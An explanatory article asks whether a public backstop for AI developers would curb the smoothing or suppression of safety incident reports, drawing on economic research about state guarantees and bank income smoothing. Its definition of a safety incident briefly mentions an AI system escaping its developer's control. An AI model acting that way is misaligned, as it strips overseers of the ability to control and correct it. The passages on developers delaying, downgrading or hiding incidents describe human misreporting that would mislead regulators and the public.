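# Does a public backstop for AI developers reduce incentives to smooth reported safety incidents, as state guarantees do for bank income?

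## What are income smoothing, a state guarantee and a safety incident report?

A public backstop is a promise, or a common expectation, that the state will bear part of a firm's worst losses. Banks have had backstops for decades, and Dantas, Merkley and Silva (2023), in *Government Guarantees and Banks' Income Smoothing*, found that European banks did less to make their reported income look steady when state backing grew, and more when the state withdrew it. The question is whether AI developers who expected similar protection would have less reason to smooth their reports of safety incidents. AI developers partly meet the two conditions needed for the bank result to apply to them: fear of very large losses must be what makes a poor safety record damaging, and outsiders must eventually be able to find out what a developer left out.

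### How a bank smooths its income

Income smoothing means moving reported income between periods so that it looks steadier than it was. A bank's main tool for this is the loan loss provision, the charge it takes against income for loans that it expects borrowers not to repay. Provisions add to a reserve, and loan losses reduce it. American Banker's *A Bathtub View of Loan-Loss Reserves* describes setting the reserve's level as "part art and part science". Managers have room to choose because they can't know how many borrowers will default over the next year. Bushman's *Transparency, Accounting Discretion, and Bank Stability* (2016) describes the usual pattern, in which banks build up reserves when earnings are high and loan losses are low, and draw them down when earnings fall.

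Suppose a bank's income averages 100 a year. After deducting the provisions its managers believe they need, it earns 140 in the first year and 70 in the second. The managers decide to shift half of the first year's 40 above average, so they book a provision 20 larger than they believe they need. In the second year, the surplus in the reserve lets them book 20 less than they otherwise would.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
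|---|---|---|---|
| True income | 140 | 70 | 210 |
| Extra provision | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Reported income | 120 | 90 | 210 |

The fall in income from one year to the next shrinks from 70 to 30, while the total stays at 210. The table follows the model in the appendix to Dantas and colleagues. If x₁ and x₂ are true income in the two years, μ is average income, and s is the share of the first year's deviation from μ that the manager shifts to the second, then reported income is (1 − s)x₁ + sμ in the first year and x₂ + s(x₁ − μ) in the second. These add up to x₁ + x₂ for any value of s.

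The manager has to pick s before knowing x₂, and so is betting that a more ordinary year will follow a very good or very bad one. If the second year had brought in 130 instead of 70, the bank would have reported 120 and then 150, a bigger change than in its actual income.

Studies disagree on how much European banks still smooth their income. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires banks to provide for expected losses as well as those already incurred, which leaves more to judgement. *Expected credit losses and managerial discretion*, a study of 403 banks in the European Union, found more aggressive smoothing in the first years of the new rules. Jakubíková (2022), in *Profit smoothing of European banks under IFRS 9*, could not confirm smoothing in EU data from 2015 to mid-2021.

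### Why investors dislike volatile income

Managers smooth income because they think investors treat uneven earnings as a sign of risk. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 finance executives and found that 96.9% preferred smooth earnings when cash flows were the same. Asked why, 88.7% agreed that investors see smooth earnings as less risky, 79.7% that smooth earnings make future earnings easier to predict, and 57.1% that investors would accept a lower return. To get smoother earnings, 78% said they would give up some economic value.

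A survey like this records what executives believe about investors, which may differ from how investors behave. The executives also said they would rather postpone a project or cut research spending than adjust the accounts. So the survey is better evidence that executives want steady numbers than that they adjust the accounts to get them.

Theory offers two reasons why wanting smooth earnings might be rational. *Why do firms smooth earnings* argues that volatile earnings give well-informed investors a bigger advantage over the rest. Shareholders who may have to sell at short notice lose money to those investors, so they want the manager to smooth. The second reason comes from a 1988 model by Brett Trueman and Sheridan Titman, which Hunt, Moyer and Shevlin (1997) summarise in *Earnings Volatility, Earnings Management, and Equity Value*. Lenders, customers and workers cannot see how risky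 a firm is, so they estimate its chance of bankruptcy from the swings in its reported earnings and offer worse terms to a firm that looks risky. Dantas and colleagues built their bank model on this second idea.

The second idea also fits banks better, since a bank's lenders include depositors, who can withdraw their money at once. *How government guarantees give banking customers peace of mind* (2023) traces the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 to customers who were frightened by volatile reports. Such customers fear tail risk, the chance of a rare and very large loss, because an ordinary poor year would not cost them their deposits.

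### Guarantees, rescues and indemnities

An explicit guarantee is a backstop set out in law or a contract. Germany's Landesbanken, a group of large state-owned banks, had one. LBBW's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* names its two parts: *Anstaltslast*, roughly the public owner's duty to keep the bank able to operate, and *Gewährträgerhaftung*, the owner's duty to pay the bank's creditors if the bank could not. The broadcaster DW reported that this backing gave the Landesbanken top credit ratings. The guarantee ended at midnight on July 18, 2005, but the states kept backing older debt until 2015.

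An implicit guarantee is a backstop that investors expect although nobody has promised it. The standard example is a bank that is "too big to fail", meaning investors think its collapse would do so much damage that no government would allow it. *Why implicit bank debt guarantees matter* (Denk, Schich and Cournède, 2015) explains that, unlike with a written promise, the state has no obligation to pay, charges no fee and may even deny that the guarantee exists. Investors still act on the expectation. Bushman reports research by Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton, which found that lenders charge small and medium-sized financial institutions more when those institutions take more risk, and that this link is much weaker for the largest ones. Denk and colleagues estimate that implicit guarantees save banks up to about 1% of a country's annual output in borrowing costs, and up to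 3% in a crisis. They also note the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.

A backstop, whether explicit or implicit, can be a rescue or an indemnity. A rescue is public money, credit or contracts that keep a failing firm operating or repay its investors. An indemnity is a public promise to pay damage claims against a firm, usually above a set amount. The distinction rarely matters in banking, because the people a failed bank harms are mostly the people who lent to it. It matters more for an AI developer, which could injure many people who never invested in it or bought anything from it.

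Suppose a court awards $10 billion in damages against a developer whose assets are worth $3 billion.

- With no backstop, the victims collect at most $3 billion and the firm is finished. The other $7 billion never threatened its owners, because they had nothing left to lose. Such a firm is judgment-proof: it cannot pay the damages that a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.
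- With an indemnity for everything above $1 billion, the firm pays $1 billion, the state pays $9 billion and the victims receive the full award.
- With a liability cap of $1 billion, the firm again pays $1 billion, but the victims go without the remaining $9 billion. The firm's position is the same as under the indemnity.
- With a rescue, the state puts in enough money to keep the firm running or to repay its lenders. Whether the victims see any of it depends on the terms.

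The European bank evidence is about the last of these. Dantas and colleagues use "investors" to mean the shareholders, lenders and depositors whom a guarantee protects. Any conclusion about indemnities therefore needs other evidence.

### What a safety incident report is, and how a developer could smooth one

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or escaped its developer's control. A safety incident report is the developer's account of such an event to a regulator or the public, whether required by law or voluntary. A useful report gives the date, what the system did, how serious the result was and what caused it. Seriousness and cause are matters of judgement, much as future loan losses are for a bank, and the developer usually knows far more about both than the report's readers do.

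Incident smoothing means making a safety record look steadier or milder than it was. A developer can delay a report until a quieter period, downgrade an event (say, from a near escape to a software fault), or merge several events into one entry. It can also leave an event out, which is called suppression.

Suppose a developer has eight incidents in one year and two in the next. If it delays reporting three of the eight until the second year, it reports five each year. As with the bank's 120 and 90, the record looks steadier and the total is unchanged. If it never reports those three, it reports five and then two, and the total is permanently three short.

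Smoothing changes when income is reported, but the total is tied to the firm's cash. In one model of smoothing within the accounting rules, described by Hunt and colleagues, reported earnings over the life of a firm, before depreciation, must equal its cash flow from operations. A manager can delay the reversal of an adjustment for some time. Most of the executives whom Graham and colleagues interviewed hoped that growth would absorb the reversal, but they conceded that in a firm that keeps declining, small adjustments can end in large write-offs. Bushman describes the same thing in banks that delay recognising loan losses. The unrecognised losses carry forward, and the bank has to absorb them later, possibly in a recession. An incident that a developer hides may also come out, through an injured user, a former employee or a journalist, but that depends on luck and other people's effort rather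 than on a bookkeeping rule.

Suppression also distorts the average, which income smoothing leaves unchanged in the bank model. The investor in that model already knows the bank's average income and is unsure only how widely income varies around it, so the manager can only make the variation look smaller. A developer that reports seven incidents out of ten lowers the apparent average as well, and the average is what most readers of a safety record want to know first. Delaying reports without omitting any is the form of incident smoothing closest to what the European banks did. Evidence about banks therefore applies less to suppression, which is the more worrying form.

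Income smoothing also involves understating good results, which has no parallel in incident reporting. A bank that smooths understates its profit in good years to build a reserve for bad ones. A developer has no motive to build a similar reserve by reporting incidents that never happened.

### Does smoothing inform or mislead?

Smoothing can conceal a firm's results, but many accounting researchers think it can also give investors accurate information. A manager often knows that part of a good year's income came from luck. By holding that part back, the manager reports a figure closer to what the firm can earn year after year. For outsiders to believe the figure, something must deter weak firms from imitating it, and theorists have suggested several deterrents. In one model, reporting more income early brings forward the tax bill, which only firms with good prospects can afford. In another,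 auditors, regulators and courts punish managers who signal falsely.

Hunt and colleagues tested the idea on about 2,200 American firms between 1982 and 1994. They estimated how much of the steadiness in each firm's earnings came from its managers' discretionary accounting choices, and how much market value investors attached to each dollar of those earnings. Investors paid more per dollar where managers had smoothed, and those firms' later results were consistent with managers having signalled something real about profitability. According to Research Square's summary, research by Peter Demerjian, John Donovan and Melissa Lewis-Western found that smoothed earnings also gave lenders a better picture of a borrower's credit risk.

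The contrary evidence is more directly about banks. Bushman and Williams (2012), in *Accounting Discretion, Loan Loss Provisioning and Discipline of Banks’ Risk-Taking*, compared banks in 27 countries. Where banks used provisions to smooth earnings, they added less capital as their assets grew riskier and shifted more risk onto deposit insurers. Bushman and Williams take this as a sign that smoothing kept outsiders from seeing the risk and pressing the bank about it. Where banks used the same discretion to provide early for losses they foresaw, outside discipline was stronger. For corporate borrowing, Amiram and Owens (2018), in *Sign reversal in the relationship between income smoothing and cost of debt*, found that the blurring effect of smoothing outweighs its signalling effect in some predictable settings. The survey by Graham and colleagues also gives the signalling explanation little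 support, since only 24.3% of executives agreed that smooth earnings clarify a firm's true performance and 26.0% disagreed.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a bank is smoothing its income or reserving prudently, as one American case shows. In the late 1990s the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, accused the bank SunTrust of using its reserves to manage earnings. SunTrust defended its policy, then agreed to cut reserves by $100 million, or 13%, and to restate three years of results. According to American Banker's *OCC and Fed Join Forces To Curb SEC Campaign*, two federal bank supervisors responded with a letter saying they worried that banks might be reserving too little.

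For banks, the case that smoothing misleads seems stronger. Hunt and colleagues left financial firms out of their sample, and they relied on an estimated split between discretionary and ordinary accounting that they admit could be wrong. Countries differ in many ways besides their banks' accounting habits, which weakens the 27-country comparison, but that comparison does cover banks.

Some incident smoothing could make reports more informative, as income smoothing can. A developer that waits until its engineers have traced a cause may file a better report than one that files within the hour, and one that merges forty occurrences of the same fault into a single entry may confuse a regulator less. But the comparison is limited. Smoothed income can inform investors because they can treat a one-off swing as noise when estimating a firm's long-run earnings, whereas a sudden cluster of eight incidents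 may be the most useful part of the record for someone trying to prevent the next accident.

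## Why might a guarantee lead a bank to smooth its income less?

A bank manager who smooths income wants the bank to look safer to lenders than its raw figures would make it look. If the state will cover the worst losses, lenders care less whether the bank is safe, so the manager gains less by persuading them that it is. Silva, who co-wrote the European bank study, gives roughly this explanation in *How government guarantees give banking customers peace of mind*, saying that guarantees prepare banks for extreme situations and so reduce the pressure to make their reports look consistent. But a guarantee may also change how much risk the bank takes and how closely anyone checks its accounts. The appendix to *Government Guarantees and Banks’ Income Smoothing* models all of these effects, some of which encourage more smoothing.

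### The manager's choice without a guarantee

In the model, as in Trueman and Titman's, a bank's true income, x₁ in the first year and x₂ in the second, follows a bell curve around the average μ. Income varies more at a risky bank than at a safe one. The manager knows which type the bank is, but the investor who is about to buy its new debt doesn't, and initially believes it is safe with probability p.

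After seeing x₁, the manager chooses s, the share of x₁'s deviation from μ to shift to the second report. The manager first reports r₁ = (1 − s)x₁ + sμ, then r₂ = x₂ + s(x₁ − μ).

The investor sees only r₁ and r₂, and uses them to revise p by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

p′ = p·a(r₁)·a(r₂) / [p·a(r₁)·a(r₂) + (1 − p)·b(r₁)·b(r₂)]

Here a(r) is the height of the safe bank's bell curve at income r, and b(r) is the height of the risky bank's. The safe bank's curve is taller and narrower, so reports close to μ raise the investor's belief that the bank is safe, and reports far from μ lower it.

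Suppose an investor is trying to judge whether the bank that earned 140 and then 70, against an average of 100, is safe or risky. The standard deviation of income, the usual measure of spread, is 15 for a safe bank and 30 for a risky one, and the investor starts out thinking the two types equally likely. If the bank reports its true income, the investor ends up only 6% confident that it is safe. If it reports 120 and 90 instead, the investor ends up 63% confident. Managers of both safe and risky banks gain from smoothing in this way, so in this model a steady record is weak evidence of safety.

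The manager cares what the investor believes because that belief sets the price of the bank's debt. Suppose the investor would pay A if certain that the bank was safe and a lower amount, B, if certain that it was risky. An investor who assigns probability p′ to the bank being safe pays B + p′(A − B). If A is 100 and B is 90, smoothing raises the price in this example from 90.6 to 96.3.

Against this gain the manager has to set the cost of smoothing, which grows with s because larger adjustments are easier to detect. Dantas and colleagues split the cost in two: I(s) comes from investors' scrutiny and G(s) from the government's. The manager chooses s to maximise

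F(s)(A − B) + B − I(s) − G(s)

where F(s) is the average value of p′ over all the second years that might follow x₁. The manager needs an average because x₂ is still unknown. Leaving aside the extremes of no smoothing and complete smoothing, the best s satisfies the first-order condition

F′(s) × (A − B) = I′(s) + G′(s)

F′(s) is the rise in the investor's expected belief from a little more smoothing. Multiplying it by the price gap A − B converts it into money. On the right, I′(s) and G′(s) are the extra costs of that smoothing. The manager keeps smoothing until the extra gain no longer exceeds the extra cost. The net gain from further smoothing must also be falling at that point, which ensures that the point is a maximum and not a minimum.

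In Trueman and Titman's model, a manager either smooths income or doesn't, and smoothing has a fixed cost. If that cost is zero, the manager smooths whenever the accounting rules allow it. Dantas and colleagues let the amount of smoothing vary, so in their model a guarantee can reduce smoothing without ending it.

### Four effects of a guarantee

The tail-risk channel works mainly through the price gap. With the standard deviations above, a safe bank's income would fall below 40 about once in 32,000 years and a risky bank's about once in 44 years. A guarantee that pays only in such years is worth a good deal to the risky bank's lenders but almost nothing to the safe bank's. B therefore rises more than A, the gap between them shrinks, and a bank gains less from looking safe. Dantas and colleagues assume in their model that a guarantee adds more to the value of debt when the bank's income is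 more volatile.

Other evidence also makes it plausible that a rescue lowers tail risk. According to the economics site VoxEU, the bank bailouts of the 2008 crisis reduced financial institutions' tail risk, and guarantees helped lower banks' funding costs in countries that investors regarded as safe, such as the United States.

The government-monitoring channel is another reason to expect less smoothing. A state that may have to pay for a bank's losses has a stronger incentive to inspect the bank's accounts, which raises G′(s).

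Two other channels would lead to more smoothing. In the investor-monitoring channel, investors who expect the state to repay them have less reason to study the bank's provisions, so I′(s) falls and the manager is less deterred from smoothing. In the risk-taking channel, moral hazard may lead the bank to take more risk, which makes its true income swing more and gives the manager more to hide.

| Channel | What the guarantee changes | Predicted smoothing |
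|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | The price gap between safe and risky banks' debt shrinks | Less |
| Government monitoring | Officials look harder, so smoothing costs more | Less |
| Risk-taking | The bank takes more risk and has larger swings to hide | More |
| Investor monitoring | Investors look less hard, so smoothing costs less | More |

The main formal result in the appendix adds the four effects together. Smoothing falls if the effects of tail risk and government monitoring outweigh those of risk-taking and weaker investor monitoring, and rises otherwise. The model doesn't fix the size of any of these effects, so theory alone can't show whether smoothing rises or falls. Dantas and colleagues argue from their bank data that the tail-risk channel is the strongest.

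Tail risk and government monitoring could each lead a guaranteed bank to smooth less, so a fall in smoothing does not by itself show which of them caused it. If the cause is tail risk, the promise of public money is enough to reduce smoothing, but if it is monitoring, that promise would achieve little without inspectors.

### A worked example

The direction can easily change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose again that debt is worth 100 if the bank is safe and 90 if it is risky. Let each unit of s raise the investor's expected belief by 0.3, so that moving half of the deviation raises it by 0.15. Let the combined marginal cost of smoothing, I′(s) + G′(s), be 5s.

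The marginal gain from smoothing is 0.3 × (100 − 90) = 3. Setting this equal to the marginal cost, 5s, gives s = 0.6, so the manager moves 60% of the first year's deviation. At that level, the higher debt price is worth 1.8 to the manager and the smoothing costs 0.9, for a net gain of 0.9.

Suppose the state offers a guarantee that raises the value of the safe bank's debt from 100 to 101 and the risky bank's from 90 to 97. The gap between them falls from 10 to 4, the gain from a little more smoothing falls to 1.2, and s falls to 0.24. The net gain falls to about 0.14. Each of the last three rows in the table adds one further change to this guarantee.

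| Case | Safe debt | Risky debt | Marginal cost | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 100 | 90 | 5s | 0.60 |
| Guarantee, tail-risk channel only | 101 | 97 | 5s | 0.24 |
| Guarantee, and officials look harder | 101 | 97 | 6s | 0.20 |
| Guarantee, and the risky bank takes more risk | 101 | 93 | 5s | 0.48 |
| Guarantee, and investors look less hard | 101 | 97 | 2s | 0.60 |

In the last row, weaker scrutiny by investors exactly cancels the tail-risk effect, because the price gap and the marginal cost of smoothing both fall by 60%. In this simple example, the guarantee reduces smoothing only if the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than the cost does. If the risky bank took more risk and investors also scrutinized it less, the manager would move the whole deviation and so smooth more than before the guarantee.

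In the full model, unlike in the example, the investor's belief does not rise at a constant rate as the bank moves more of a deviation into the second year. If the bank moves all of it (s = 1), the first year looks exactly average and the whole surprise appears in the second. Beyond some point, therefore, extra smoothing brings no further gain, whatever it costs the bank.

### How much depends on the assumptions

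The manager in the model wants only to sell debt at a good price. Real managers have other reasons to smooth, and a guarantee for lenders may not affect them. In *Why do firms smooth earnings*, the pressure to smooth comes from shareholders who fear trading against better-informed investors. *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders* (Acharya and Lambrecht, 2012) describes another motive. Suppose outside shareholders own 90% of a firm that earned 100. The insiders who run it are due 10, but they keep 19 if they can persuade the outsiders that the firm earned only 90. Outsiders tolerate this as long as reported income matches what they expected, so insiders report the expected figure and absorb the difference themselves. Reported income is therefore smooth, even though nobody in the model dislikes risk or worries about a rare disaster.

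Dantas and colleagues seem to accept that shareholders matter. They left Germany's savings banks out of their study partly because those banks had no private shareholders and so, they argue, less incentive to smooth. That argument is hard to reconcile with a model in which the incentive to smooth comes entirely from selling debt. The model also requires lenders to reward steady income, and Amiram and Owens found settings in which lenders do not.

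A bigger simplification is that the investor takes the reports at face value, so the updating formula treats r₁ and r₂ as true income. If the investor knew that the manager always moves half of the deviation, smoothing would gain the manager nothing, because the investor could work out true income from the reports. A report of 120 would mean that the bank earned 140, and the following report of 90 would include 20 left over from the year before.

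In other models, managers manipulate earnings even though investors know about it. Acharya and Lambrecht describe a 1989 model by Jeremy Stein in which managers inflate current earnings by secretly borrowing from future ones. The market expects this and "is not fooled", but managers have to do it anyway because investors would discount an honest figure too. In Acharya and Lambrecht's own model, outsiders also form correct expectations on average. They can see the firm's sales but not its costs, so they need time to work out whether a jump in sales reflects a real improvement, and reported income moves only gradually towards its new level.

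Kirschenheiter's model in *Can 'Big Bath' and Earnings Smoothing Coexist as Equilibrium Financial Reporting Strategies?* produces smoothing whether investors are naive or correctly infer what the manager is doing. But a manager with very bad news, instead of smoothing, reports the lowest earnings possible, a "big bath" that makes later years look better. In the model of Dantas and colleagues, the manager always moves a bad year's result towards the average. Smoothing therefore probably doesn't depend on investors being naive. It is less clear that a guarantee would reduce smoothing in the same way if investors could partly see through the smoothing, and Dantas and colleagues do not work out that case.

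The government makes no decisions in the model either. Its scrutiny is simply a cost to the bank that rises with the guarantee, and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator with choices of its own could change the result. A supervisor who feared setting off a run might prefer to leave a weak bank's smoothing alone, and the guarantee would then increase smoothing through this channel. Officials also do not all want the same thing, as the dispute over SunTrust's reserves showed.

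In the model, the cost of smoothing depends only on how much income the manager shifts, not on the direction. Dantas and colleagues expect that hiding a bad year by setting aside too little for loan losses would in practice cost more than hiding a good one by setting aside too much, but they think the main result would be similar if the model included this difference.

Then there is the algebra. For the two monitoring channels, the signs are simply assumptions. For tail risk and risk-taking, the proof says that the signs follow "with some algebraic manipulation" and does not show it. The tail-risk effect has two parts. One is the shrinking price gap, and its sign does follow from the assumption that a guarantee is worth more to a riskier bank. The other is that the guarantee removes disasters from the range of second years over which the manager averages, and the sign of this part depends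 on how the first year went:

- After a good first year, smoothing moves a surplus into the second year, where it would soften a disaster. With disasters out of the calculation, that benefit disappears and the manager smooths less, as the proof requires.
- After a bad first year, smoothing moves a shortfall into the second year, where it would make a disaster look worse. With disasters out of the calculation, smoothing becomes more attractive, which works against the shrinking price gap.

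The tail-risk prediction is therefore more secure for banks hiding good years than for banks hiding bad ones.

The appendix's assumptions also do not settle the sign of the risk-taking effect. Extra risk widens the price gap only if it lowers the value of the risky bank's debt by more than the safe bank's. Under those assumptions, a guarantee could lead previously safe banks to take more risk while leaving the risky ones unchanged. The two types would then become more alike, and the reward for looking safe could fall.

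Perhaps the most important assumption is that a bank's income follows a bell curve. A bank with twice the standard deviation then has larger swings in normal years and a far higher chance of ruin, which is why an investor who fears ruin would study year-to-year income. If a bank's worst losses came from something that leaves no trace in normal years, such as a crash in a market that had been calm for a decade, lenders could learn little about the danger from steady income and would have no reason to reward it, with or without a guarantee.

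### When a guarantee makes a bank safer

The risk-taking channel concerns whether guarantees make banks reckless, as is commonly believed. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) shows that this depends on how many of a bank's lenders can see what it is doing.

In their model, a bank lends out money that comes partly from its owners and partly from lenders. The loans pay R with probability q and otherwise pay nothing. The bank can raise q by monitoring its borrowers more carefully, at a cost that rises with the square of q. It repays its lenders only if the loans succeed. If they fail, the government repays the lenders with probability γ. A share θ of the lenders can observe q and adjust their interest rate to it, while the rest have to guess q in advance and charge a fixed rate, i. The bank's best choice is

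q = {R − (1 − k)[γr + (1 − γ)(1 − θ)i]} / c

where k is the owners' share of the funding, r is the risk-free interest rate and c sets the cost of monitoring. The square brackets contain the part of the interest bill that does not respond to the bank's own care. The larger that part is, the less the bank keeps when its loans succeed, and the less it bothers to monitor.

A guarantee changes what the bank pays for funding in two ways. First, the bank pays a flat rate that ignores risk, whereas informed lenders would have charged it more for any extra risk. This is ordinary moral hazard, and it lowers q. Second, the guarantee spares the bank the high rate i that uninformed lenders charge because they fear default. The bank then has more to lose if its loans fail, which raises q.

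Cordella and colleagues run a simulation with R = 7, c = 10, r = 1 and k = 15%. With those values, the outcomes at the two extremes are:

| Who can observe the bank's risk | Repayment chance, no guarantee | Repayment chance, full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All lenders | 70% | 61.5% |
| No lenders | 54.4% | 61.5% |

The same guarantee makes the transparent bank riskier and the opaque bank safer. In the simulation, the effect changes direction when 38.5% of lenders are informed, though Cordella and colleagues intend the numbers only as an illustration.

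This poses a problem for the model of Dantas and colleagues, in which the investor cannot observe the bank's risk at all. Cordella and colleagues find that a guarantee makes a bank more careful in that case. If that were right, the risk-taking channel would reverse and might well predict less smoothing too.

In two extensions of the model, a guarantee can increase risk-taking, which is the more familiar result. If a rescue also pays shareholders, it insures the people who control the risk. This always weakens their incentive to be careful, and the effect can outweigh the benefit of cheaper debt. If the bank can choose how much of its owners' money to put in, a guarantee leads it to borrow more and take more risk, whether or not its lenders are informed. Capital requirements limit that response by setting how much of their own money owners must put in, and an industry without such rules would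 have no similar check.

Empirical evidence mostly supports the familiar view that guarantees encourage banks to take risks. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) studied the German savings banks that Dantas and colleagues left out. After losing their guarantees, these banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers and charged the others more. The average borrower's credit score improved by 7.7% and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. *International evidence on government support and risk taking in the banking sector* (Brandao-Marques, Correa and Sapriza, 2013) found that banks with more government support took more risk in an international sample, especially before and during the 2008–2009 crisis. The link was weaker where the law restricted what banks could do. The German evidence is stronger because comparisons across countries have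 other possible explanations, such as governments supporting banks that were already risky.

*Guarantees, risk shifting and credit crunches* (Machado and Pereira, 2026) presents a model in which guarantees can stop funding from freezing but encourage banks to move into projects with lower expected returns and higher volatility. It seems reasonable to think that this risk-taking pushes banks towards more smoothing, though the size of the effect is less certain.

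In one version of Cordella and colleagues' model, which bears more directly on reporting, a bank can pay for disclosure that lets a larger share of lenders observe its risk. The bank does so because informed lenders charge it lower rates when it behaves carefully. A guarantee reduces this benefit, so the bank discloses less, and under a full guarantee it pays for no disclosure.

A guarantee may lead a bank to smooth its income less because its lenders care less about risk, which also drives the tail-risk channel. The manager then has less reason to disguise risk, but also less reason to reveal it. This does limited damage to a bank's reporting, because the law requires the bank to publish accounts every year and the manager mainly chooses how to shape them. A firm that could choose whether to report at all might respond to a guarantee by reporting less.

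## What happened to banks' smoothing when guarantees changed?

*Government Guarantees and Banks' Income Smoothing* examines two European episodes. Dantas and colleagues think the creation of the Eurozone in 1999 made investors more confident that governments would rescue banks. Banks there then smoothed their income less. The Landesbanken smoothed more after losing their explicit guarantees, a change agreed in 2001 and fully effective in 2005. The reasons for these shifts in smoothing are harder to establish, especially for the Landesbanken, which began lending to riskier companies at about the same time.

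### How researchers measure smoothing

Nobody outside a bank can see how large a provision its managers believed they needed. Researchers therefore look at many banks over several years and check whether provisions rise when income before provisions rises. In its simplest form, they estimate

provision = a + b × (income before provisions) + controls

where b is the extra provision that goes with each extra euro of income, and the controls are other things that affect provisions, such as the growth of the economy. A positive b suggests smoothing, because the bank sets more aside in good years and less in bad ones.

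If the bank in the earlier example, which earned 140 and then 70, needed provisions of 20 each year, its income before provisions was 160 and then 90.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before provisions | 160 | 90 | |
| Provisions without smoothing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Provisions with smoothing | 40 | 0 | 0.57 |

When the bank smooths, its provisions fall by 40 as its income falls by 70, and 40 divided by 70 is 0.57.

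The provisions in the last row could also be honest estimates. Managers who expected to lose 40 on the first year's loans and nothing on the second year's would book the same provisions, and b would again be 0.57. Researchers try to distinguish smoothing from honest estimates by controlling for changes in non-performing loans, which are loans that borrowers have stopped paying as agreed.

To estimate the effect of a change in a guarantee, researchers measure how much b changed at the affected banks and subtract the change at unaffected banks. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b fell from 0.30 to 0.20 in the countries that adopted the euro and from 0.30 to 0.27 elsewhere. The estimated effect would be −0.10 − (−0.03) = −0.07.

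The subtraction also reduces the problem that honest provisions can rise with income. That relationship drops out of the estimate if it stays the same after the change or shifts equally in both groups, but not if one group of banks changes the kind of lending it does.

### The Eurozone in 1999

Dantas and colleagues used 4,425 bank-years (one bank's accounts for one year) from ten of the eleven founding Eurozone countries. They seem to have left out Spain because of dynamic provisioning, a rule that makes banks build up general reserves as their lending grows. Banks under such a rule would appear to smooth income whether or not their managers wanted to.

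The comparison banks were in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European countries outside the euro, including Denmark and the United Kingdom. Smoothing fell at banks in the euro countries relative to these banks. *Government Guarantees and Banks' Earnings Management* (Dantas, Silva and Merkley, 2017), an earlier version of the research, reports that the fall was statistically and economically significant and persisted after controlling for other effects of the euro on banks and the wider economy.

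As a further check, they matched euro banks with similar banks elsewhere. When they used each comparison observation only once, they had 846 observations on each side, and 509 (60%) of the comparison observations were American. In the same years, the Securities and Exchange Commission's campaign against excess reserves, which led SunTrust to restate its accounts, probably made American banks smooth less too. If so, the comparison understates the fall in smoothing in the euro countries, which makes the result more credible.

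It is less certain that guarantees grew at all in 1999. No government promised its banks anything new. In the 2017 version of their paper, Dantas and colleagues inferred a stronger implicit guarantee from the greater relative importance of the member countries' banking systems. They later noted that Eurozone banks received cheaper funding and significant capital during the financial crisis. But they also note that during the Eurozone debt crisis, weakening public finances made major banks in some countries riskier. A government that has given up its own currency can't create money to rescue its banks, so investors in 1999 might reasonably have expected less protection in some member countries.

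The strength of a government's finances seems to affect how banks report. Silva (2020), in *Fiscal Deficits, Bank Credit Risk, and Loan-Loss Provisions*, found that worsening deficits went with more bank distress and higher provisions. This supports the idea that an implicit guarantee is worth more when the state can afford it. A weaker guarantee may therefore lead banks to set aside more for losses they really expect, and if they do so mostly in good years, this could look like smoothing in a regression.

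The euro's introduction also brought capital markets closer together, may have created new opportunities for growth, and ended doubts about whether the currency would go ahead. Uncertainty had peaked in the second half of 1998, by the measures Dantas and colleagues used. Any of these changes could have made banks' income steadier or easier to predict, and so reduced the need to smooth it.

To address the worry that banks' own reporting caused the change in guarantees, the paper argues that banks did not bring about the monetary union, quoting Joseph Stiglitz's remark that it was "a political project, not an economic one". This argument doesn't separate the effect of guarantees from the euro's other effects. The paper also tests whether changes in bank performance could explain the result, and estimates how strong unmeasured influences would have to be to account for it. The second test, devised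 by the economist Emily Oster, assumes that unmeasured influences resemble the measured ones in how they relate to the euro's arrival. The paper concludes, with suitable caution, that greater guarantees "are associated with" less smoothing.

Another weakness of the data, which Dantas and colleagues acknowledge, is that the panel covers only six years, fewer than is usual in research on smoothing. They kept it short to avoid the collapse of technology shares, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Scandinavian banking crisis of the early 1990s. Since smoothing moves income between years, a short panel may measure it badly. The result held when they kept only banks with at least four years of data (4,315 bank-years) and only those with at least five (3,537 bank-years).

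Few banks reported their non-performing loans. Requiring data on changes in these loans would have cut the sample to 1,123 bank-years, 1,041 of them from Italy and none from Germany, Austria, Belgium or the Netherlands. Controlling for loan loss reserves would have left 1,813, again mostly Italian. Dantas and colleagues chose the broader sample, which was probably right for a claim about the Eurozone. But their main estimates cannot directly show whether a bank that raised its provisions also had more non-performing loans.

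Fonseca and González's *Cross-country determinants of bank income smoothing by managing loan loss provisions* uses a sample of similar size, 4,546 bank-years, but from 41 countries, which makes it better for studying why banks in some countries smooth more than banks in others. The euro episode has the advantage of a change with a known date that affected only some countries.

Comparing Germany's public and private banks could also test whether stronger guarantees explain the reduced smoothing. German banks supplied 949 of the 1,926 euro observations in the version of the match that allowed observations to be reused. Germany's public banks already had explicit guarantees in 1999, so a stronger implicit guarantee should have changed little for them. If they reduced their smoothing as much as the private banks did, something other than guarantees was probably responsible.

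### The Landesbanken after 2001

The withdrawal of the Landesbanken's guarantees is a clearer event, because the protection was written into law and the date is known. Germany's private banks complained to the European Commission in December 1999 that the guarantees were illegal state aid (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014, *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*). The Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2001, and the two sides reached a compromise on July 17, 2001, well ahead of schedule. Because the agreement came so quickly, the banks are less likely to have adjusted their accounts in advance.

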